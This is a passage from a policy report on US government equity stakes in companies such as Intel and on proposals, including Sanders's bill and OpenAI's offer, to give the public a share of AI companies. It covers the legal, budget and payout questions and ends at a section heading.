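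Sanders wants a public fund with both a large share of the profits and real power over the companies. Neither Intel nor U.S. Steel is a model for that. The government has a large claim on Intel's value but almost no control over the company, and it has a veto at U.S. Steel but no claim on its value. The Intel deal does resemble his plan in that the company handed over shares under political pressure and received only money it had already been promised.

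### Announced deals and money spent

In its July headline, Fortune wrote that the government had "invested" $27 billion. CFR had also used "invested" in June, and wrote that the DFC had "executed" six transactions and the Defense Department had "conducted" seven. By July, CFR had changed this to say that the government had "announced investments", the DFC had "pledged" its six deals and the Defense Department had "disclosed" its seven. The later wording is more accurate because many of the deals are unfinished.

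Roytburg described the nine quantum-computing deals that Commerce announced in a single week as closer to term sheets, outlines that the parties still have to turn into contracts. The awards of 22 October are at the same stage. Commerce signed letters of intent for $389 million in research money, including up to $175 million for the fusion company Helion, and will take non-voting shares in return. If a negotiation fails, the government will spend nothing and own nothing, but someone may already have counted the deal in a total of federal stakes.

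It is also unclear how much of the total buys equity. USA Rare Earth, a mining company, agreed in June to give the government 16.1 million shares and 17.6 million warrants as part of a package with up to $277 million in federal funding and up to $1.3 billion in loans. Counting the loans makes the package almost six times as large. CFR describes its total as the value of deals "involving direct ownership", which could include or exclude loans. The company must repay the loans but not the funding, so a total that includes loans overstates what the government has paid for its shares.

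The GlobalFoundries deal has the opposite problem, because the United States is to receive a stake while putting up little or none of the main investment. In October, Japan agreed to finance two of the chipmaker's New York plants with up to $21 billion, and the Commerce Department is to receive about 4% of the company. That would raise its holding to about 7%. Trump valued the holding at more than $2 billion, while Ehsan put it at $1.8 billion based on the share price.

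Anyone can check the terms of a stake in a listed company in securities filings and calculate its value by multiplying the number of shares by the share price. Vulcan Elements, which makes magnets, and xLight, which develops equipment for chip factories, are private and file nothing with the regulator. Their value is the one investors agreed on in the last private sale, if there was one, and outsiders may never learn it.

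The total is thus a fair guide to how many companies the administration has approached and which industries it favours, but a poor one to what the government has spent. It is almost useless as a measure of what the government owns, because it counts original commitments and leaves out later changes in share prices. Since the deals, Intel's shares have more than doubled, while those of Lithium Americas had lost about half their value by Jefferies' count in the summer.

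### Rival counts

CSIS put the total at $10 billion. Intel accounts for almost nine-tenths of that, but only a third of CFR's total. CSIS and CFR disagree less than their totals suggest, because CSIS was writing earlier, when there were fewer deals, and counted federal funds committed "in exchange for equity stakes", which appears to exclude loans.

The Cato Institute counts companies rather than deals, as CFR does, so a company with three federal awards appears once on Cato's list. The list includes warrants that the government hasn't used, deals that aren't final and the U.S. Steel golden share. It leaves out the DFC because Congress explicitly authorized that agency in 2018 to buy minority stakes, and Cato is mainly concerned with purchases that Congress did not clearly approve. Cato's count was 34 on 2 October (Smitson, 2026, *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*)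 and 40 three weeks later (DeHaven, 2026, *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*).

Ehsan attributes the difference between Cato's count of 40 and CFR's 43 to the DFC deals, but they can't fully explain it. CFR had six DFC deals in July, and without them its count would be 37, three fewer than Cato's. Cato must include at least three companies that CFR omits or treats as part of another deal. Jefferies attributes 22 deals to Commerce, compared with CFR's 24, probably because the bank assigned the shared deals to the other agency.

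CFR's list includes only deals that one administration has announced since January 2025, but the federal government held stakes before then. Counting the DFC's older investments would make the number of holdings much larger. The agency has put money into nearly 70 funds, companies and projects abroad in eight years, as Henagan (2026) wrote in *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy*.

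### Whether the stakes amount to a strategy

Schena says separate agencies made the purchases independently, and the record mostly supports him. The government has no common method for valuing stakes and no common rule for selling them. Two agencies have also dealt separately with USA Rare Earth. Commerce negotiated for shares in the company, and the DFC may acquire more because it arranged a warrant in a Brazilian mine that the company is buying. *The Shareholder State* calls the deals "improvised" and concludes that Washington is assembling the portfolio before it has worked out how to manage it.

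Kevin Hassett likened the Intel stake to a "down payment" on a sovereign wealth fund, which suggests a plan, but his remark is weak evidence of one. Roytburg places it just after the Intel deal, while Ehsan dates it to July 2026. If Roytburg is right, more than a year has passed without a fund. A down payment also implies that the buyer knows what the full purchase will be, but a sovereign wealth fund would need rules that nobody has applied to these shares.

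The purchases share the aim of securing supplies that officials agree the country lacks. Nine of the first 16 deals were in critical minerals, and the government increased its spending there after China restricted exports of rare earths in April and October 2025. In spring 2026 the Defense Department set up an Economic Defense Unit, nicknamed Deal Team Six internally, whose financiers sometimes invest alongside the Commerce Department. It would be fair to call this an industrial strategy, but it is not yet an investment strategy, in which someone decides how much risk the whole portfolio should carry. A third of the committed money is in one chipmaker, a concentration that a cautious fund manager would avoid.

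Jonathan Hillman, who maintains the CFR tracker, argues that the government will have to track its investments' performance and adjust its holdings, but shouldn't measure returns only in dollars. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, is harsher, calling the stakes bids for control without an exit strategy. The lack of an exit strategy is well supported, but the charge of seeking control fits the golden share better than most of the other stakes, because the government usually accepts a minority stake with few or no votes. The Intel documents suggest that the government's real leverage came from grants and the president's goodwill, both of which it had before it owned any shares.

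Neither party seems likely to abandon the practice. DeHaven quotes Daleep Singh, a deputy national security adviser under Joe Biden, as saying that industrial policy is "here to stay" and needs permanent institutions.

### The case for government shareholding

The administration is buying stakes mainly because the United States depends on other countries for supplies. The United States imports 72% of its rare earths from China, CSIS reports, and China does more than 90% of the world's rare earth refining. Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips. A blockade or an export ban could therefore stop American factories. Private investors have little reason to pay for insurance against this, because the whole country would share the benefit.

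That argument supports spending public money, but not necessarily public ownership. *The Shareholder State* makes the case for ownership by comparing shares with loans and grants. A young mining company that borrows must repay the loan even if its technology takes years to work. A grant avoids this, but if the company succeeds thanks to public money, the profit goes to its existing owners. Shares let the company take the risk without debt and give taxpayers part of any gain, but taxpayers must also accept losses. Private investors may follow, knowing the government has a reason to want the company to survive.

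Little of this applies to the large AI developers, which raise vast sums without federal help. The country depends mostly on them for AI. Only the taxpayer's claim to a return applies to them, and it is strongest where public support has created the value. A supporter of an AI fund could point to federally funded research and the government's purchases of AI services, but would have to show that these justify a claim as large as half of a company. None of the administration's reasons concerns workers who lose their jobs.

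### The economists' objections

In 2025, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of finance economists about government stakes in companies. Of the panel, 46% agreed that such stakes measurably harm a company's performance. When the Clark Center weighted the responses by confidence, as it usually does, 67% agreed and 7% disagreed. Nearly 60% agreed that such stakes substantially harm corporate governance, meaning the way owners and directors supervise a company, and 3% disagreed. After weighting, 82% agreed.

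These figures come from an article by the Cato Institute, which opposes the stakes and describes "a large majority" on both questions. Before weighting, fewer than half of the panel agreed that stakes hurt performance, though few disagreed. Only the weighted results show a majority. The result on governance is much clearer.

Amit Seru of Stanford pointed out that a government may bend regulations in favour of companies it partly owns, which could offset the damage from poor management. The company then does well at the expense of its competitors. Trilogy Metals, a Canadian company with mines in Alaska, shows how this can work. The administration took a 10% stake and promised to speed up permits for a road the company needs. Part of the administration's warrant depends on the road being built, so the officials who decide on the permits work for a government that gains if they approve them.

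Governance suffers even if the company prospers, because managers have to please both investors and politicians. Cato asks whether any president could stand by in an election year while U.S. Steel moved jobs out of Pennsylvania. Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago doubted that formally passive ownership would prevent political interference, and the pressure on Intel's board came before the government owned any shares. CSIS sees a conflict of interest in the government regulating the exports of chipmakers whose shares it holds. Personal interests can add to such conflicts. Roytburg reported that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel stock in March 2026. No one has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by his children holds his assets.

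Intel's rise does not refute the economists, because nobody can say how the company would have done with the same grants and no government shareholder. Nvidia bought Intel shares at $23.28 in a deal that closed in December 2025, and by early November its holding had also more than doubled. Both owners gained from the demand for AI chips. Similarly, MP Materials' shares had risen by more than 60% by the summer, but the company also had a guaranteed price for its magnets, so the government's stake may have contributed little.

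Cato concedes in its article that a sovereign wealth fund with small holdings and no votes would probably have little effect on companies' performance, good or bad. The economists' objections are therefore weakest against a fund that only collects a return, and strongest against the voting shares and board seats that Sanders wants.

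## Where the money from federal stakes goes

Schena's central claim is that, if the government came to hold AI shares, there are "no rules or programs currently in place" that would direct their income to offsetting AI's harms. The statutes largely support him, but they do contain a rule that sends such money to the Treasury for general use unless Congress has said otherwise.

### From a company to the Treasury

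If MP Materials pays the Defense Department its $28 million yearly dividend in cash, the department can't simply spend it. The federal law in govinfo's *Custodians of money* requires an official who receives money for the government "from any source" to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deducting anything. In a legal memo, the IRS interprets this law as requiring a deposit in the general fund, the account that receives income taxes and pays for much of what the government does. The money is deposited as "miscellaneous receipts", which means it has no assigned purpose.

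Once the dividend is in the Treasury, its origin no longer affects how it can be spent. The Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law in which Congress permits spending. Congress could appropriate $28 million for retraining the next day, but it could have done that without the dividend. While the government runs a deficit, the deposit in practice reduces Treasury borrowing by $28 million.

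The duty to deposit covers money, not shares, so the Commerce Department can hold its Intel stock for decades without depositing anything. The duty applies only when a company pays a dividend or the government sells the shares. The same would be true of shares that cost taxpayers nothing, such as the 5% of OpenAI that the company has offered the government.

### What an earmark takes

Congress has to pass a law to send income from shares anywhere other than the general fund. It has done this for a federal fund that invests in lenders serving poor communities. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal website PolicyRisk, dividends and sale proceeds from some of the fund's investments go into the fund's own account at the Treasury, where the money can earn interest and remains available until the fund spends it.

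Congress did the opposite with dividends from American shares in the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies. The 1955 law, as CounselStack reproduces it, treats them as miscellaneous receipts rather than earmarking them. An earmark for AI income thus faces no technical obstacle, and the wording could be short.

The difficult part would be deciding who gets the money. The community development fund already serves a defined group, but a fund for people harmed by AI would first need a workable test for harm.

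An earmark also might not increase total spending on its stated purpose. If a law sent $1 billion of AI dividends to retraining, Congress could cut its ordinary retraining budget by $1 billion, and workers would be no better off. Displaced workers can also get help without an earmark, since a programmer who loses a job to AI can claim unemployment insurance like anyone else. Schena's gap is between the income and the harm, so Congress could spend more on helping these workers without closing it.

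### The rules after the 2008 crisis

The federal government last held company shares on a comparable scale under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion rescue fund that Congress created in October 2008. The TARP law, as quoted in a 2009 speech in the Congressional Record, required income from the assets and proceeds from their sale to go into the general fund to reduce the public debt. The speaker pointed out that Americans had just paid their income tax into the same fund. The law's text on govinfo also requires the Treasury to report to Congress every six months on the amounts it has received and transferred.

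TARP is the best American precedent for supervising such holdings but a poor one for compensating anyone, because its rule gave none of the proceeds to people who had lost homes or jobs in the crisis. The rule's reference to public debt also changed little in practice, since any money the Treasury receives reduces its borrowing if spending stays the same.

Supervision was much stricter than it is now. Roytburg lists a special inspector general who reported to Congress every quarter, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what recipients did with their money. The present stakes have no equivalent bodies.

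Under the rescue, the government came to own about 60% of General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast on OpenAI. It sold its last AIG shares around 2012 and its last General Motors shares around 2013. The Treasury lost over $10 billion on General Motors. It had bought the shares to keep the company in business, so the loss does not make the rescue a failure. But if Congress had promised the profit to laid-off car workers, they would have received nothing.

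Other rescues have made money for taxpayers. Jonathan Hillman of the council recalled on the podcast that warrants from the 1980 Chrysler bailout earned a good profit. A law can determine where a gain goes, but workers who depend on a single company's shares would still be taking a risk.

### How the budget treats shares

The federal budget records a share purchase much as it records a grant. Henagan describes the accounting system as tracking only cash coming in and cash going out. An agency that buys $100 million of shares therefore uses up $100 million of its appropriation, even though it may be able to sell the shares for as much or more.

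Federal budget rules have treated loans more favorably than share purchases since the early 1990s. An agency that lends needs an appropriation only for the "subsidy cost", roughly the amount it expects to lose, and borrows the rest from the Treasury. With a hypothetical expected loss of 10%, a $100 million appropriation would support $1 billion in loans or $100 million in shares.

This gives agencies a reason to prefer loans even where shares would suit the purpose better. The DFC, the government's development bank, gets about $1 billion a year for all its forms of investment. Its use of equity has fallen every year since 2022, which Henagan attributes to budget pressure.

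Gains are even harder to find in the accounts. Roytburg reported that the gain on the Intel stake appeared in no budget document, because the rules do not count the value of shares the government owns. A Treasury spokesperson told her that agencies report equity "in different ways", depending on the legal authority behind each stake. The DFC, for example, says it records its holdings as investment assets. Congress would therefore have no official total to work from if it wanted to share out the government's gains.

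Leaving paper gains out of the budget has some merit. If the budget had counted Intel's June gain as revenue, Congress could have committed that money, but most of the gain had disappeared by November.

Henagan does not propose to count such gains as revenue either. Under his plan, a new equity programme would need appropriations for 85% of each purchase and would borrow the other 15% from the Treasury. After four years, the appropriated share could fall to as little as 65% if the White House budget office expected the programme to recover more than 90% of its investment. The change would require a new circular from that office, agreement from the Congressional Budget Office on how to score the programmes, and a new law.

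His reform would make it easier for agencies to buy shares, but it would not help Schena's workers, because a programme that earned more than it had borrowed would return the surplus to the government's general funds.

### Which agencies may own shares

If an agency had no power to acquire its shares, a court might order it to give them up, and there would be no income from them to allocate. This risk varies greatly between agencies.

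| Agency | Legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DFC | A 2018 law that explicitly allows equity investment | Congress designed it for projects abroad |
| Commerce | Chiefly the CHIPS Act | An Intel shareholder disputes that it allows the government to demand shares |
| Defense | No settled answer; officials have cited the Defense Production Act and the Industrial Base Fund | Neither law mentions buying equity |
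| Energy | Supply-chain laws | Congress gave it no explicit equity power |

The DFC's position is the clearest because Congress debated the question and answered it in the statute. Congress has also given equity powers to the Small Business Administration, according to CFR's *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, by a former Pentagon official who ran industrial base policy under Joe Biden. She says earlier administrations used the laws behind the other agencies' deals to offer grants, loans and subsidies, and calls using them to hold shares "potentially illegal".

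The Commerce Department holds the Intel stake, so it matters most for the money. It has based more than a dozen semiconductor and quantum deals on the CHIPS Act, according to the Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*. The shareholder suing over the Intel deal argues that the act does not let the government demand equity as a condition of a grant. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says federal law authorised the deal and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

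The Defense Department's case is weaker. Press (2026) concludes in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that the department's equity purchases are probably unlawful. The White House budget office had asked Congress to include a power to buy equity in the defence bill for fiscal 2026, which suggests it doubted the department already had that power. Congress did not include it, but the department went ahead with its purchases. When senators later asked for the legal reasoning, a Pentagon official promised to submit a request for it and would not say how long that might take.

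One possible legal basis for buying shares is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources, defined as materials, services, processes or equipment. To cover shares, the department's lawyers could argue that raising capital is a "service" needed for production, but that would stretch the definition considerably. The president must also personally certify a shortage and notify Congress, and Congress must authorise in advance any spending above $50 million. The president can waive these conditions, but Press found no notice and no disclosed waiver.

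The Industrial Base Fund pays to strengthen military suppliers. In December 2025 Congress listed the forms those payments may take, and equity is not among them. Congress also gave the fund $5 billion that year for "investments" in critical mineral supply chains, a term that usually includes buying shares.

Press is a law student, and the department has not yet defended its purchases in court. Press also allows that the department may have other powers to rely on, including its broad freedom to set contract terms. *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power* (Mueller, 2026) provides further evidence of Congress's reluctance. It reports that lawmakers declined to pass proposals to let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, a lending office, seek equity. Mueller's source, one unnamed person, took this as a message that the office lacks the authority. That inference is plausible but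 not conclusive, because legislators can drop a proposal for many reasons.

Few people are in a position to challenge these deals. Companies that receive federal money seldom want to sue, and courts usually dismiss suits from outsiders who can't show that a deal harmed them. Press thinks a competitor might succeed when the government buys from a company it partly owns. For instance, the Defense Department is putting $1 billion into the missile business of L3Harris, and a rival that lost a contract to that business could argue that the government had a financial interest in the winner.

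Even undisputed legal ownership of the shares would not settle Schena's question, because a law can let an agency own shares and leave the income to the general fund.

### What Intel's gain would pay

In the Intel deal, the government gave up profit-sharing terms that could have brought in cash without a sale of shares. Such terms require a company to pay the government part of its profits above an agreed level. Roytburg does not give the level or the percentage, and for a company that pays no dividend, the payments might have been small or a long way off.

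Divided among some 340 million US residents, the late-July paper gain of about $33 billion comes to

$33 billion / 340 million = $97

Each person would get this payment only once, because the gain can't be spent again. At the 4 December share price, the gain was $17 billion, which would give each person $50.

Even the July figure is on the high side. Commerce had received only two-thirds of the shares, and the gain on those comes to about $65 per resident. If the government had all the shares and selling them lowered the price by 10%, it would receive $37.8 billion. That is $28.9 billion more than the $8.9 billion cost, or $85 per resident.

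Who is eligible affects the size of each payment far more than the share price does. If the July gain went only to the 15 million workers whom Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs thinks AI could displace over a decade, each would get $2,200, a noticeable sum but less than most people earn in a month.

Before anyone was paid, the government would have to win or settle the shareholder's lawsuit, Intel would have to meet its milestones for the remaining shares, and Commerce would have to sell. The hosts of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast think a sale is unlikely. The government wants Intel to be strong, and a large sale would hurt the other shareholders and probably lead to more lawsuits. Hillman said officials were giving very little attention to how they would exit their investments. He could imagine a fund partly insulated from politics occasionally selling small amounts, which would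 affect prices less.

The proceeds of any sale would go to the general fund, and Congress would have to pass a law to pay them out. Congress would not need the sale to make such a payment. It could borrow $33 billion and send everyone $97 while Commerce kept its shares. The case for linking the payment to the stake is political, because people may defend a payment more firmly if they see it as a return on something they own.

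### Legislation since July 2026

A president cannot create the earmark by executive order. An order could tell agencies to keep a common register of their shares or to sell them on a schedule, but statute requires agencies to deposit the proceeds, and only Congress can permit them to spend the money.

The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 is the bill most likely to change the rules on federal shareholding. *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio* (DeHaven, 2026) describes the Senate committee's version, which would set up a Defense Department equity account in the Treasury and let the Office of Strategic Capital buy shares with it. The office could put no more than $500 million into any one company and could not take board seats. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) adds that the bill would stop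 the department from using the Industrial Base Fund for equity.

These provisions would give the Pentagon a firmer legal footing, but they would not help create a fund of AI shares. The office could invest only in critical minerals, materials and chemicals, and in batteries. DeHaven describes the limits on purchases at length but does not mention where dividends or sale proceeds would go. If the new account could keep them, the money would probably pay for more defence investments.

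A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would also allow equity stakes, within tighter limits. The government could invest only in companies that cannot raise private equity on reasonable terms, and it would have to keep its total holding below 15% and sell when commercially feasible. The leading AI developers would not qualify, because they can raise private equity on such terms. The act was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

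Reports differ on how far the defence bill has got. Press described the Senate version in September as already enacted by the Senate. But *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), written in mid-October, treats that version as the work of the Armed Services Committee, whereas the full House had passed its own. The later account is more likely to be right.

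On 10 November the two chambers' committees were still negotiating a final text. That day, groups ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Demand Progress sent the committees' leaders a letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026). The groups asked the committees to drop the equity provisions, partly because Congress would vote on the first purchase and then have too little control over the money in later years. Dropping the provisions would not give Congress that control over the shares the Pentagon already has, and the legal basis for those shares would remain doubtful.

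## Proposals for giving the public a share of AI companies

No existing law would create a fund of AI shares, so supporters of one have to design it. Schena lists five questions that the government would have to answer first:

1. Would it buy the companies' stock, or get it through a tax or some other arrangement?
2. Who would choose the companies?
3. Where would the money for the investments come from?
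4. How would the investments earn income?
5. What would happen if the companies turned out to be uncompetitive or unprofitable and their shares fell?

Sanders has answered most of these questions in a bill. OpenAI has answered some in a policy paper and private talks, and the White House has answered almost none.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders would obtain the stock through a tax that companies pay in shares. Under the text of his bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each company must issue enough new shares to leave the government with 50% of the total. If a company has N shares and the government is to own a fraction s of it, the number of new shares is

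s × N / (1 − s)

To give the public a half stake, a company would issue as many new shares as it already has. A company with one billion shares would issue another billion, and an investor with a 10% stake would be left with 5%. The company would lose no cash, and its existing shareholders would bear the whole cost. The new shares must match the old ones class by class, so founders who control a company through shares with extra votes would also lose half their voting power.

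Whenever a company later issued shares, whether to raise money or to pay staff, it would owe the fund an equal number, although Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax. New companies would owe the tax once they grew large enough.

The bill defines the companies by what they do, so officials would have little say in choosing them. It covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other hardware for AI, advanced robotics, or AI models that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. That includes many companies that are not among the largest. A maker of AI-guided factory robots would have to hand over half of its shares if it had $201 million in sales, but none if it had $199 million. Customers would have to report AI purchases of more than $25 million to help the tax authorities find the companies, according to Sanders's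 summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

Companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI business from the rest of the company within 90 days. The AI business could not belong to the rest of the company, lend to it or share directors with it. Google and Meta could no longer use their advertising profits to pay for AI research.

A seven-member commission in the Treasury Department would manage the fund. The Senate majority leader would list candidates for four seats and the speaker of the House for three. The president would choose from these lists, subject to the Senate's approval. No more than four members could belong to the same party. None could own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years.

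The commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and "financial solvency", but not high returns. The directors could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. With exactly half the votes, the commission could usually block a proposal but could not pass one alone.

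The government would pay nothing for the shares, so Schena's question about financing largely doesn't apply. Dividends and other gains would go into a Treasury trust fund, separate from the general fund. This is the kind of rule Schena finds missing, but it would not direct the money to people harmed by AI. Congress could spend the money on payments to everyone and on health care, education, housing and the environment, and the bill gives displaced workers no priority.

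The payments are also less certain than Sanders suggests. His office says the bill would "guarantee" that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's lives. But the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, so nobody would receive anything until Congress passed a second law.

The owner of half a company bears half of any fall in its value, so if share prices fell, the fund would shrink and so would its yearly payments. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not, but that is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares. The bill forbids the fund from rescuing a failing AI company.

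Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it and has not become law.

### OpenAI's fund and its 5% offer

In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. OpenAI's introduction to the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to the passage reproduced in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would hold a diversified mix of long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in companies that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens.

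The mix is an advantage over Sanders's fund, because the companies that build AI may not be the ones that profit from it. If competition makes AI cheap, most of the gain will go to businesses that use it, and a fund that owns only AI companies will miss that gain. A diversified fund would also lose less if AI shares fell.

OpenAI's paper leaves the source of the stock for policymakers and AI companies to settle together. Sam Altman has been more specific elsewhere. Gardels quotes his idea that companies above a certain size should pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares. If the fund never sold any, its part of each company after n years would be

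1 − 0.975ⁿ

That comes to almost 5% after two years and 50% after about 27. Altman told Sanders in June that he could not support a 50% stake (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*), but his own formula would eventually produce one.

OpenAI's latest figure is much smaller. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that its executives had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values that stake at $42.6 billion, because investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

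MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* reports that Altman wants every leading American developer to contribute a 5% stake to a national fund modelled on Alaska's. It notes that his plan stops well short of government control. But Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join. In a voluntary scheme, any company can decline, and those that expect the largest profits have the most to lose by joining.

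### The White House

Trump ordered officials to plan a national fund in February 2025. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, quotes the order's aim as "to promote the long-term financial health and international leadership of the United States". Leddy writes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Trump also wanted to lighten the tax burden on families and small businesses, and did not mention AI as a reason. She cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one.

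AI companies first became a public part of the plan in June 2026. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Trump told journalists on 5 June he had spoken to all of the companies and there were concepts in which "pieces could be given to the American public". He expected people to like AI better if they benefited from it, so he seems to have seen the idea partly as a way to win over public opinion.

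Ma also cites the news site NOTUS, which reported that officials and executives were discussing voluntary transfers of shares, the returns from which would go to public purposes such as payments to households. Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. Industry sources expected stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Fortune (2026). Vance also supported AI stakes later in June but added no terms.

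Munis cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A fund would keep the shares together and let the government decide how to spend the income, whereas the accounts would give each child a small holding. Most workers who lost their jobs to AI would be too old to have an account.

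In early July a source told Reuters that the White House and Anthropic had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that the administration had released no details as of July. The government still had no stake in an AI developer in early December, so the AI income that Schena writes about was hypothetical.

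### Other companies' positions

Sanders's bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry leaders who support an AI sovereign wealth fund, but this exaggerates their agreement with him. The bill quotes Musk proposing a "universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government", which would not require a fund.

Anthropic suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI as one of several ideas. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many workers would probably need long-term income support. Roll Call quotes him suggesting that a basic income could be financed by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

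Anthropic has also made the proposal that comes closest to filling Schena's gap. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that a recent Anthropic paper called for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to disruption by AI. "Pre-distributive" means that people would own the assets before the gains arrived, so the government would not have to tax the gains and redistribute them later. Because priority would be based on exposure, nobody would have to prove that they had lost a job to AI. But who received priority would depend on which of the rival measures of exposure the government chose.

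### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 a year

Sanders's office says that his fund would be worth $7 trillion "at current valuations" and that a 5% yearly payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The division is right:

0.05 × $7 trillion / 340 million = $1,029

A payment of exactly $1,000 would cost $340 billion, or 4.9% of the fund, and leave $10 billion for running costs. It is less clear that the fund would be worth $7 trillion or have the cash to make the payments.

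For a half stake to be worth $7 trillion, the covered businesses would have to be worth $14 trillion. Neither the press release nor the summary lists the companies behind this estimate. Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion, and half of Anthropic about $483 billion, based on the $965 billion value that Deutscher's figures imply. Half of Nvidia, which is worth roughly $5 trillion, would add $2.5 trillion. These three stakes total $3.4 trillion, less than half of the claimed amount. The rest would have to come from businesses worth another $7.2 trillion, many of them inside Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, whose AI operations have no market price of their own.

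The $7 trillion estimate is within reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that eight large technology companies with significant AI activities account for more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. But the estimate depends on how much of each company counts as AI. It also assumes that share prices would not fall when investors learned that the government would control half of the votes. If prices fell by 30%, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and the payment would be about $720.

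Finding the cash is harder. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from shareholder dividends. Private investors would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to distribute twice what the fund needed:

$350 billion / 0.5 = $700 billion a year

For comparison, the Congressional Research Service cites a projection of close to $600 billion for all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. Anthropic would have had to pay shareholders about $48 billion of the $700 billion, which is more than its annual revenue, running at nearly $47 billion as of May, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI projects a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, and Musk's company xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025.

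Roll Call reported that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies are not profitable. Munis reported that when asked what would happen if that continued, Sanders said, "We will see what happens," and added that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. That is a fair answer to worries about losses, but it does not explain where the $1,000 would come from.

A fund whose companies pay no dividends can still raise cash by selling shares. If Sanders's fund sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% in the first year and to about 30% after ten years. Each payment funded this way would reduce the government's control, which is what Sanders values most. The bill says no payment may "require" a sale. Roll Call describes this as a ban on selling, though the wording may let the commission choose to sell. The commission's costs also have to come out of the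 fund, so without dividends it would need to sell shares even to pay its staff.

The alternatives to selling shares are no better. The fund could borrow against its shares, but it would have to repay the loan from later dividends or sales. The commission could use its votes to press for dividends, but that would leave the companies with less to invest.

A 5% stake would have the same shortage of cash and be worth far less. The table assumes that each fund can pay out 5% of its value a year. The last column divides that payout among 1.5 million workers, the number who would lose their jobs each year if the Goldman Sachs forecast is spread evenly over a decade.

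| Fund | Value | Yearly payout | Per resident | Per displaced worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 | $1,420 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90.9 billion | $4.5 billion | $13 | $3,030 |
| 5% of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 | $23,300 |
| 50% of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 | $233,000 |

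The Fulcrum, a news site, puts the starting value of Altman's plan somewhat higher, at $800 billion, and estimates a potential net gain of $1.4 trillion to $2.5 trillion. That would take about two decades at growth of 5% to 7% a year, and the fund could not pay anyone in the meantime.

How much a displaced worker would receive depends more on who else is paid than on the size of the stake. A 5% stake in the whole industry could pay each displaced worker more than $23,000. Sanders's fund would be ten times as large but would give each person about $1,000 if it paid everyone equally. The 5% stake in OpenAI alone would be too small to support either displaced workers or the whole public.

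### The constitutional challenge

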